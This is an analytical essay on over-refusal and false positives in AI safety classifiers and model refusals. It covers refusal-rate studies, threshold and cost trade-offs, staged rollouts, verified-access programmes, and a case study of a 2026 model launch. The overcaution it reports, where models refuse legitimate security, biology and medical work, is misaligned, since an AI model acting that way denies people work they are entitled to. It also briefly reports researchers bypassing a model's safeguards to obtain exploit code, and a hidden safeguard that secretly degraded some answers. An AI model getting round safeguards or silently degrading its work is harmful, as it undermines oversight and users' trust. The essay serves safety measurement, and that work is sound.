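*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from legitimate defenders, and three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague and deflecting answers as refusals. The rate ranged from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening, and was 34.3% for malware analysis.

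Telling the model about the competition or the user's permission didn't help. The model refused 21.8% of prompts with such statements, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, although some of those prompts might have been accepted on a second try without rewording.

Words such as "exploit" and "payload" nearly tripled the refusal rate, from 11.2% to 30.5%. But given the overall rate of 12.2%, only about 5% of prompts contained such words. They appeared in roughly one refused prompt in eight, so a test set built around them would miss most refusals.

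Newer models can still be worse for legitimate users. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cyber-related coding tests, but also refused legitimate requests more often.

How often biologists are blocked depends heavily on which model they use. Weidener and colleagues tested models on RefusalBench's benign prompts, which concern human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Refusal rates ranged from 0% for four models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6.

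"Biologists" is also too broad a group. Across four Anthropic models, the refusal rate on benign prompts was 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% for designing enzymes. DeepSeek R1 refused very few prompts, but almost all its refusals concerned bioinformatics scripts. Switching models can therefore change which biologists are blocked as well as how many.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing peptides that bind a cobra toxin, which is similar to antivenom work. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and agent software. Nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often than 46 other tasks that concealed a real hazard, usually in an attached file. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the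 filter blocked 40% of routine attempts, while the model itself refused only 4%.

The routine tasks often contain alarming words, and Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might refuse some of them. The rates therefore don't measure how often an ordinary biologist gets a refusal.

Among clinicians, refusal rates depend heavily on the branch of medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The paper's breakdown implies a refusal rate of about 30% for questions from the exam's basic-science part but only about 3% for the more clinical ones, so a student revising physiology would have met about ten times as many refusals as one revising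 diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 each refused no more than 0.4% of any text benchmark.

Fable 5 refused 99.4% of cases on RareBench, a benchmark in which models suggest likely diagnoses of rare diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues reran the 1,115 refused cases without telling the model that it was assisting a physician. It still refused 99.7% of cases in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic diseases in children. It refused 48.8% in a much smaller collection, where the cases it answered mostly involved autoimmune diseases in adults.

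The paper attributes these percentages to the original prompt, but they match only the rerun. The figures for all four collections add up to 1,011 refusals, which is the rerun's total. Under the original prompt, Fable 5 refused almost everything, whatever the disease.

A model can also fail clinicians when it does answer. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) studies models that check treatment recommendations for tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer care. A model may label a recommendation "unsupported" even though it has partial support and deserves a clinician's review. The paper calls this clinical over-refusal, but also applies the term when a model labels such a recommendation fully supported. A team measuring harm from hardening should count that second error separately because it is too permissive.

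### What the model is told about the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less-educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% without a biography. It refused to answer these users' questions on subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power but answered the same questions for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap.

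These models are now outdated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies may caricature real people. Comparing a biography with no biography can't show how much of the gap came from the user's traits rather than from adding any biography at all.

A larger study, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), suggests that personas affect refusals less than the choice of model does. It covered 15 personas, 16 open-weight models, three text-classification tasks and nine wordings. The researchers sampled combinations at random and calculated how far the refusal rate moved, on average, when they fixed one factor. The model had the largest effect, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

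Averaged across models and tasks, refusal rates ranged from 4.24% for an able-bodied persona to 14.67% for a Black persona. When rating how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. The two Llama 2 models refused far more than the others, and including them partly affected how the factors ranked.

This isn't a replication of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' result, because the prompts didn't present the persona as the user. They asked how, say, a Black person would classify a text, so a refusal might mean that the model declined to speak for a whole group rather than that it refused to help a Black user.

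A developer can cause extra refusals by describing the workplace in the prompt. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on OR-Bench prompts with and without a prefix saying that the model served a supreme court. The prefix raised Llama 3.1 8B's average refusal rate across five topics from 16.8% to 46.4% in French and from 16.4% to 52.4% in German. Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without it. A court that deployed Llama with such a prefix would get far more refusals than tests without the prefix suggest.

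### Languages

*HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused only 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%), but 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused just two, so OpenAI seems to have nearly closed the gap between languages, at least for explicit refusals.

A classifier trained on unbalanced data can flag harmless text because of the language it is written in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose developers at first translated only the harmful training examples. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. To correct this, the developers balanced harmful and harmless examples in every language.

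In some languages, the main problem is that models refuse too little. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that in languages with less training data, models often answered harmful requests as well as harmless ones. A low refusal rate in Swahili may therefore mean weak protection, so each language needs its own test set of paired harmful and harmless requests.

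### Testing each group

A team should choose its groups in advance by occupation, topic, language and product. Product matters because the same base model may need different rules in different products. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant, and Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform for verified life scientists shouldn't have the same standard as a consumer chatbot. The team should also test some combinations separately, such as nurses who write in Zulu.

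Each group then needs a test set drawn from its real work, such as published research or defenders' prompts. Wintermute and colleagues also tagged every task by biosafety level, type of biological agent and kind of risk, so a developer can see which kinds of task are refused most.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) offers an alternative to invented biographies for testing non-native English. A language model rewrites the same question at several levels of proficiency, with separate settings for features such as vocabulary and spelling. People should check that the rewrites keep the question's meaning, and adding some real questions from language learners would make the test more convincing.

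A test set's variety matters as much as its size. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that its screening system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.03% on the false refusal rate. But the plans were fixed templates filled in with different cell types and genetic details, so they weren't independent samples of real research and barely tested the effect of wording. The system's developers found two wording-related causes of false refusals outside the test set.

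Small groups need more test items than their share of traffic would give them. Suppose a team samples each topic separately and gets these invented results:

| Topic | Share of benign traffic | Requests tested | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 97% | 20,000 | 2 | 0.01% |
| Medicine | 2% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Security | 0.6% | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Biology | 0.4% | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

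The average rate of wrongful blocks, weighted by traffic, is about 0.052%. Security and biology make up 1% of traffic but nearly three quarters of the wrongful blocks.

With only two errors among the general requests, the true average could be from about 0.04% to 0.08%, so the team should also test more ordinary traffic. The requests in each topic have to be chosen at random, because prompts chosen for their difficulty, like those in the multilingual benchmark from *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), would inflate the average.

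The team should report the worst group's block rate beside the average, with an interval for each. Suppose a new version of the defence cuts the rate for security to 1% but raises the rate for biology to 7%. The average falls to about 0.048%, which looks like an improvement, but biologists now have two more requests blocked in every hundred. Because this compares many groups, the team should confirm the worst result on fresh data.

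### Finding affected users without profiling them

A team can't calculate how often nurses are blocked unless it knows which users are nurses. It could infer people's jobs, education or nationality from their conversations, but this would create sensitive records, and the guesses would often be wrong. Someone might later use the same labels to restrict accounts, harming the people the team meant to help. Simulated personas avoid the privacy problem, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point out, but they can't show what happens to real users.

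The topic of a request is often a good stand-in for the user's occupation. The team can label each request by topic, add up the results and discard the link to the account. Because defences mostly depend on a request's content, its topic may predict wrongful blocks better than the user's occupation would.

Inaccurate topic labels hide how often some users are blocked. If half the requests labelled "security" are really about something harmless like home alarms, and none of those are refused, a true refusal rate of 5% for security work will look like 2.5%. Even accurate topic labels won't show whether people with limited English are refused more often than fluent speakers asking about the same subject.

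Volunteers can fill some of these gaps by stating their occupation and first language and letting the team review their requests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing real interactions for this kind of research. People who have already had trouble are the most likely to volunteer, which would exaggerate the rate of blocked requests, so it is better to recruit through employers or professional bodies before a new defence launches. The team should then examine all the volunteers' requests, not just the ones they complain about.

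Programmes that verify security professionals or scientists provide firmer evidence of occupation, but their members may get looser safeguards than unverified colleagues. To estimate how often the standard defence blocks those colleagues, the team could run it in shadow mode on the traffic of members who consent, recording what it would block without enforcing its decisions.

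## Choosing the threshold, releasing in stages and watching the result

After measuring a classifier's errors, a team has to choose the threshold, a single number that affects every user. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate users. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a safety detector for models that read both images and text, notes that a developer can change the threshold without retraining the detector or the model.

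### The threshold curve

An ROC curve plots every possible threshold as a point, with the share of benign requests blocked on the horizontal axis and the share of attacks caught on the vertical axis. A perfect defence would reach the top left corner, catching every attack and blocking no benign requests. A defence that guesses at random follows the diagonal. The AUC mentioned earlier is the area under this curve, but most of that area is irrelevant to a busy service, because a team that can accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1% will use only the leftmost thousandth of the plot.

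Teams often start from the highest acceptable false positive rate, much as developers do when they set thresholds on WildChat. *DACTYL* (2025) does this for detectors of AI-written essays, where a false positive means accusing an honest student. The team should set the threshold on benign items that it didn't use in training. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee for this procedure. If the threshold flags at most a share q of m independent safe examples, then with probability 1 − δ the true false positive rate is no higher than

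q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With 100,000 examples, a q of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.53%. This is much looser than necessary for a single threshold because the formula covers all possible thresholds at once. A calculation for this threshold alone gives about 0.12%. Neither limit applies to how many attacks the defence misses.

Many teams simply use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two specialised safety classifiers had their best F1 scores at around 0.1. Changing the threshold had little effect on a third model, Gemma 3 27B, which often flagged too much, so a team using that model would need a better detector.

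The curve also depends on the attacks in the test. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the guardrail gave lower harmfulness scores to XSTest's unsafe prompts than to those in AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. Raising the threshold therefore let through more of the XSTest prompts. A team that tested only on AdvBench might think it could block fewer legitimate users with almost no loss of security.

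### Comparing two defences

Suppose a service receives 10 million benign requests and 1,000 attacks a day. The team tests two defences at three thresholds each, chosen so that both defences block the same share of benign requests. The numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Benign requests blocked | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 0.05% | 90% | 88% |
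| Low | 0.5% | 94% | 99% |

The seller of B could make it look better than A by comparing B's catch rate at its low threshold, 99%, with A's at its high threshold, 80%. At the same false positive rate, A catches more attacks at the high and medium thresholds, and B catches more at the low one. The team could also compare false positive rates at the same catch rate. To catch 90% of attacks, A has to block 0.05% of benign requests, and B somewhat more. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in 2025, when it held its classifiers' robustness constant and measured how their size affected false positives on chemistry questions.

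Published results often give only one of the two rates. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cybersecurity test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI presented this as better refusal of inappropriate requests. Without a matching figure for legitimate requests, readers can't tell whether Astra is better at distinguishing the two or refuses more of both.

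A model's own refusals have no threshold to adjust, so testing the model gives a single point. The models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused very different shares of clearly harmful prompts, so comparing only their over-refusal rates has the same flaw as comparing A at a high threshold with B at a low one.

### Adding the costs

To choose among the six options, the team has to decide how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrongful block:

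total cost = missed attacks × cost of a missed attack + wrongful blocks × cost of a wrongful block

The last three columns show the total daily harm, counting each wrongful block as 1 unit and each missed attack as 10, 100 or 1,000 units.

| Option | Missed attacks | Wrongful blocks | Total at 10 | Total at 100 | Total at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high threshold | 200 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 201,000 |
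| A, medium | 100 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 105,000 |
| A, low | 60 | 50,000 | 50,600 | 56,000 | 110,000 |
| B, high threshold | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 401,000 |
| B, medium | 120 | 5,000 | 6,200 | 17,000 | 125,000 |
| B, low | 10 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 51,000 | 60,000 |

The best option is A with a high threshold if a missed attack does less than 40 units of harm, A with a medium threshold between 40 and 500, and B with a low threshold above 500. The team therefore doesn't need an exact figure. Two colleagues who estimate the harm at 100 and 300 should both choose A with a medium threshold.

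The number of attacks matters as much as the harm each one does. If attacks fell from 1,000 a day to 100, the boundaries would rise from 40 and 500 to 400 and 5,000. A lower threshold can therefore be justified during a wave of attacks but not after it.

Varying the cost weights is a good check on a choice of threshold only if the threshold affects the test results. *NEXUS* (2026) tested 25 combinations of cost weights for a system that checks an AI agent's plans before they run, and arrived at the same thresholds each time. But on the synthetic benchmark it used, the system caught the same unsafe plans and blocked the same safe ones wherever the thresholds were set, so the result is no evidence that those thresholds would suit real traffic.

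### When one missed attack could be catastrophic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, arguing that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It accepted that this would produce many false positives. It said that narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

The cost formula shows that this argument is powerful but hard to check. Suppose a missed attack has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster ten billion times as bad as a wrongful block. On average, a missed attack is then 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, and B with a low threshold is easily the best option. If the chance is one in a billion, a missed attack is 10 times as bad on average, and A with a high threshold is best. Nobody can estimate such a chance accurately, and a developer that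 guesses too low may not be able to undo the harm.

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) makes the opposing case for cybersecurity. He argues that attackers can use open models with fewer restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, while defenders who rely on restricted cloud models lose time with every refusal. His main example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's usual cloud model refused to help with the investigation, and switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response.

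If Bianco is right, wrongful blocks can make attacks more successful. In the example, moving from A's medium threshold to B's low one stops 90 more attacks and wrongly blocks 45,000 more requests each day. If one in 500 of those extra blocks left a defender exposed to an equally harmful attack, the security gain would disappear.

A related objection is that the formula counts any harm nobody estimates as zero. Anthropic acknowledged that its biology blocks would frustrate legitimate users. But its August 2026 announcement doesn't estimate how much work those users lost or how many harmful requests the revised classifier misses, so outsiders can't check either side of the tradeoff.

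Anthropic and Bianco are partly discussing different risks. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious biologist capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If that is true, Bianco's objection about open models is weak for biology. It is stronger for cybersecurity, where he thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and where attackers and defenders need much of the same help.

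Three studies could settle several of these points. Testing restricted and open models on the same harmful tasks would show how much attackers would gain by using the restricted ones. Timing defenders during simulated incidents, with and without the safeguards, would show how much the safeguards slow them down. Reviewing flagged traffic would show how many real attacks the safety margin stops.

No such test would measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a 2026 critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, criticises the assessment for relying largely on subjective evidence and calls for independent review. Outside reviewers could catch errors and bias, but they would also have to use judgement. People who agree on all the evidence may still disagree about how many small, certain harms to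 accept to avoid an unlikely but enormous one.

### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release limits the damage if the team has chosen a bad threshold. The team might apply the new defence to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then 50%, then everyone, with several days at each stage. Accounts that still have the old defence form a comparison group. Because both groups use the service on the same days, a wave of attacks or a change in what people ask about should affect them equally.

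The team should assign accounts to the two groups at random, and keep each account in its group throughout. If it assigned individual requests instead, someone could retry a blocked request and have the retry handled by the other defence. For business customers, assigning whole organisations is usually better, since colleagues share files and automated jobs.

Before the release, the team should write down which results will trigger a rollback. Suppose the service receives 10 million requests a day and the team predicts from a replay that the new defence will flag 0.05% of them. When released to 1% of traffic, the defence should flag about 50 requests a day. If the team rolls back at 75 or more flags a day, chance alone will trigger a rollback on fewer than one day in 1,000, while a doubling of the flag rate will trigger one on more than 99% of days. Clustered flags would cause more false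 alarms, so the team may prefer to count affected accounts.

A looser limit could cause needless rollbacks. If the team tested each day's results at the usual 5% significance level, it would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks.

Flag counts are useful during a staged release because they are available immediately. Before moving to the next stage, the team should also review a sample of blocked requests, check the worst-affected group of users, and confirm that the defence still stops attacks. Setting limits on acceptable results in advance makes it harder for people who want to launch to explain away a bad result.

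Rolling back a new defence can reopen the vulnerability it closed, so the team should plan smaller steps, such as exempting one file type or replacing refusals with a fallback.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the gradual release of a restriction on how developers can edit earlier parts of a conversation. The restriction is meant to stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's output. It applied first to new API accounts and will affect existing accounts only when they move to future models. This spared customers whose software already depended on such edits. But because new accounts have no existing software to break, they are a poor test of how much the restriction will disrupt older accounts.

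Forlini reported in September 2026 that OpenAI planned to give a small group, including operators of critical infrastructure, full access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first. OpenAI would admit more people once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". If OpenAI published a limit, such as a maximum refusal rate on approved defensive work, outsiders could judge whether it had met this condition.

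### Giving emergency rules an expiry date

Developers sometimes have to release a defence without these steps because an attack is under way. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose*, published in early 2026, describes what happened when GitHub left on rules it had added against abusive traffic during past incidents. The rules matched patterns that had once indicated abuse, but some legitimate visitors who weren't logged in also fit those patterns. People who had made only a handful of requests got a "too many requests" error.

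The outdated rules wrongly blocked 3–4 of every 100,000 requests in the hour before GitHub removed them, less than a tenth of the 0.05% rate used in many of the examples above. GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Its engineers then had to trace requests through several layers of infrastructure, each with its own log format, to find the rules responsible.

GitHub now treats emergency rules as temporary by default, and keeping one permanently requires a deliberate, documented decision. An AI developer could do the same by giving every emergency rule an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. When a rule expires, the team can stop enforcing it but log what it would have blocked for a few days, then review the log. If the rule caught only benign requests, the team can delete it.

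### Reading live signals

Once a defence is live, the team can see how people react to it. Each kind of evidence has its own bias:

| Signal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The user rewords the request | Attackers reword requests too |
| The user leaves | Many people leave because they have finished |
| Thumbs-down | Few people click it, and some are objecting to the policy or to a bad answer |
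| Appeal | The user has to know about the block and think an appeal is worth the effort |
| Public complaint | Striking examples and well-known users get more attention |
| Audit of blocked requests | It misses vague answers, the model's own refusals and people who have stopped asking |

Comparing how often users reword or give up in the two groups removes some of these biases. A more precise method is to run the new defence in shadow mode on the comparison group, recording its decisions without acting on them. The team can then compare the sessions it would have interrupted in that group with the sessions it did interrupt in the other.

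Suppose reviewers examine the first flag in each session, without knowing which group it came from, and find 600 wrongly flagged sessions in each of two equally large groups. If users finished 480 tasks in the comparison group's flagged sessions and 330 in the blocked group's, the blocks prevented users from finishing 150 tasks, or one for every four wrongful blocks. The team can use this figure in the cost formula instead of a guess.

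Complaints and appeals are better for finding faults than for counting them. GitHub's case shows that a few public complaints can expose a problem too small to stand out in overall figures. A random audit can then show how common the problem is.

Appeals are most useful when someone examines the block itself. In a September 2026 letter about its programme for verified security professionals, Anthropic told recipients they could report suspected false positives through a form and staff would review the specific block. The letter describes this process for work covered by an existing approval, so the reports would reveal little about people outside the programme. Customers can supply some of the missing evidence by monitoring how often models refuse their requests, as Bianco advises organisations to do. This would also record cases where staff gave up and used another model.

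### Reducing the harm without moving the threshold

A clear notice can help a wrongly blocked user recover by explaining what happened and what to do next. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows a message stating that the system flagged a chat for possible cybersecurity risk. The message includes the advice "If this seems wrong, try rephrasing your request" and a link to a programme for verified users. Such a notice also makes rewording a worse measure of harm, because some people will reword a request only because they read the suggestion.

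Developers need more detail than ordinary users because they may have to change their software. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* lists features that can cause false positives in filters meant to stop help with weapons of mass destruction, including encoded text, very complex system prompts and git commit hashes (the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program). A coding tool can hardly avoid commit hashes, however. Anthropic also advises developers to log each block and retry the request automatically with an older model.

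Fallback makes each wrongful block less harmful, but it can also lead a developer to block more. Suppose a missed attack in the earlier example does 200 units of harm. If a wrongful block does one unit of harm, the best option is A with a medium threshold, which interrupts 5,000 benign requests a day. If fallback reduces the harm of each interruption to 0.2 units, the best option becomes B with a low threshold, which interrupts 50,000. The total harm to legitimate users would double, from 5,000 units a day to 10,000.

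### Verified access

A developer can also keep a strict threshold for the public and loosen the safeguards for users it has vetted. In May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August 2026 that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates. By then, OpenAI was expanding its own programme, Daybreak.

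OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
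| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. Daybreak Blue may help much more with the ordinary defensive work it is meant for, but this test doesn't measure that. Approved users have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about their work. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed hardware security keys.

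Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers by early December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
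| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Waiting times have changed as the programme has grown. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* gave a target of two business days in July 2026. Anthropic raised it to seven in early October and later set separate targets for each tier. Even two days is too long for a company that discovers a break-in and finds its model won't help, so security teams need to apply before an emergency.

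Individual applicants need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A legitimate applicant can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

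Anthropic warns that even after approval, members may still meet refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. On many products, an administrator also has to turn on access for particular people or workspaces. In Anthropic's developer console, if an organisation exceeds its user limit for a tier, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme for clients.

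Members usually have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. *Cyber Safeguards*, from the coding tool Cursor, says that Cursor can't honour customers' data retention policies for requests to these models and that Privacy Mode is off for those requests. This requirement could exclude a hospital or law firm whose contracts forbid outside storage. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for its most capable models, and it is developing a system that would keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

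Biologists have a similar programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life sciences researchers to apply for access to the model's advanced capabilities.

A team judging a verification programme has to count the people the programme leaves out. Suppose 1,000 legitimate security workers each lose five tasks a week to wrongful blocks. Half of them are approved after two weeks, and each then loses only one task a week. Over 12 weeks, the programme reduces the total loss from 60,000 tasks to 40,000. Approving those 500 people immediately would reduce it only to 36,000, while approving 800 people after the same two-week wait would reduce it to 28,000. For routine work, widening eligibility would help more than speeding up approval.

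## The case of Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer blocking legitimate users on purpose and then trying to block fewer of them. Anthropic published an account of each change to the safeguards, and outsiders ran their own checks on the model. During this period, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone for 19 days. Almost every number Anthropic published in these months has a different unit or baseline.

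### The first three days

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It released Fable 5 to everyone else, with classifiers that sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and set a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

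Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct fallbacks, so it gives an upper limit on total disruption but doesn't measure false positives. If a session had 40 requests and fallbacks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.13% of requests. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so it presumably came from people with early access, who may have used the model differently from the public.

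Results also varied widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from June, put 120 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Opus answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
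| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test's headline false positive rate of 36% means little because half the questions came from the four affected subjects, where the rate was 72%, and the rate elsewhere was zero. The test's write-up emphasizes that high-school biology had a higher false positive rate than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The result for computer security is also weak evidence, since the true rate for such questions could be as high as 18% and the test used questions about concepts, not requests to work on code.

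Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed incident response among the benign uses its classifiers aren't meant to block.

Some users did not get the promised fallback. In the MMLU test, which ran through the coding tool Claude Code, blocked requests returned an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. On Anthropic's programming interface (API), a flagged request failed unless the developer had set up a fallback.

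Early evidence suggested that Fable 5 resisted attacks well. One outside partner found that the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. But a model that refused every security-related request would also have passed the single-message test.

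### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users couldn't see. It covered requests that might speed up the development of frontier AI models, such as work on training infrastructure or chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness by altering prompts, steering its internal activity or adjusting its parameters.

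Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected within those organisations could therefore be much larger than 0.03%. If all organisations sent equal amounts of traffic, the affected ones would have had at least 30% of their requests degraded. If the affected organisations were ten times as busy as the average, the share would be about 3%.

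After objections, Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. By 11 June it had rewritten the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said it had first chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

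This argument has some merit. An attacker who gets no signal learns little about where the boundary lies, so the developer needs a smaller margin around it. The spokesperson who apologised to Fortune also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Making the safeguard visible may well have led it to interrupt more people.

The harm also depends on how much time each affected person loses. Ten researchers who each lose a day to unexplained bad output lose more time in total than thirty who each see a notice and spend ten minutes switching models. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim of very few false positives, because the affected users had no block to report and an outside test like the MMLU one would have recorded the bad output as an ordinary answer.

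### Suspension and return

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Access returned on 1 July.

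The 19-day suspension harmed legitimate users far more than the classifiers had. They could still use Opus 4.8, so the suspension was in effect a fallback applied to every session. Ordinary fallbacks affected under 5% of sessions at launch. At that rate, assuming steady use, they would take at least 380 days to affect as many sessions as the suspension did. A false positive rate would not include any of this harm.

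The suspension also complicates the case against wide safety margins. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, the bypass only unlocked requests within the safety margin. Every user still lost access to the model because of this minor bypass. Developers that fear another such order therefore have a reason to block harmless work, apart from any harm the work could cause.

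Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

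The 99% figure applies to one known technique. It is weak evidence of what happens when an attacker changes the approach, and it doesn't measure the harm to programmers whose work resembles the blocked behaviour. A test set pairing the reported requests with ordinary debugging tasks would have measured both. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock, but it announced nothing comparable for wrongful blocks.

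Complaints from programmers continued in July. *False Positives*, an article from the IT news site it-daily, describes developers whose requests to scan code for unused lines went to Opus. The most affected seemed to be people writing in C, C++ and Rust, and those whose files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so a classifier that reacted to it would flag a lot of normal code.

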